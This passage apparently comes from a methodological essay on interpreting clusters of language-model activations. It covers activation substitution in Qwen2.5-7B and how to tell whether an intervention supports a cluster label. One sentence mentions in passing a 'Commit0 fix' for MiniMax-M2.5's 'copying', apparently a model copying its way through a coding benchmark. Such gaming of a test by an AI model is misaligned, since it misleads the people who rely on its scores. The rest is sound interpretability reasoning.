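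Changing the prompt could distinguish the opinion explanation from the word-matching one. Replacing "Alice thinks it is positive" with "Alice loved it" keeps her opinion the same but removes the matching word. If the groups remain, word matching can't be the whole explanation. If they disappear, that is evidence against the opinion explanation, although the model might also have failed to understand the new wording.

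In the September 2026 study of Qwen2.5-7B, the researcher replaced the activation of a prompt's last token with one pointing towards the centre of a chosen cluster, at the same distance from the dataset average as the original. The model then continued the text, and the researcher compared the result with its normal continuation.

One prompt ended with the code "import java". Normally, the model continued with the name of a standard Java package. When the researcher used the centre of a cluster that mostly contained the word "org" in package names, the model continued with packages whose names begin with "org". Another prompt broke off after the word "was". When the researcher used the centre of a cluster of full stops at the ends of sentences, the model began a new sentence with a capital letter instead of finishing the old one.

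These examples show that later layers use the information near the cluster's centre. They are weaker evidence that the cluster is special, because replacing a whole activation changes everything it represents. The activation of a single full stop from another passage might have had the same effect. To show that the clusters matter, the researcher could compare the effects of substituting their centres, single activations, and average activations of arbitrarily chosen tokens, over many prompts.

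An intervention that produces a behaviour doesn't necessarily show why the behaviour normally occurs. Inserting the "org" activation is enough to produce "org" packages, but the model may usually produce them in some other way. Removing the supposed cause tests this more directly, as the Commit0 fix did for MiniMax-M2.5's copying. If the behaviour persists, the explanation could still be right, because the system may have a second way of producing it.

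An intervention should also affect the cluster more than other cases. Suppose an agent fails in 40% of the runs in a cluster labelled "misreads long error messages" and in 40% of all other runs. Shortening the messages reduces both rates to 25%. The change is worth making, but it helps the other runs just as much, so it gives little support for the label. If the failure rate had fallen to 15% in the cluster and stayed at 40% elsewhere, the label would have much better support. Cho and colleagues' steering experiment lacks this comparison.

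Even a large and specific effect doesn't prove that the cases form separate groups, since k-means can also split a smooth range of confidence in two. Moving an activation from the cautious centre to the confident one could make the answer sound more confident, as predicted. If moving it halfway then produced a moderately confident answer, that would suggest that confidence affects the wording but that the boundary between the clusters is arbitrary.
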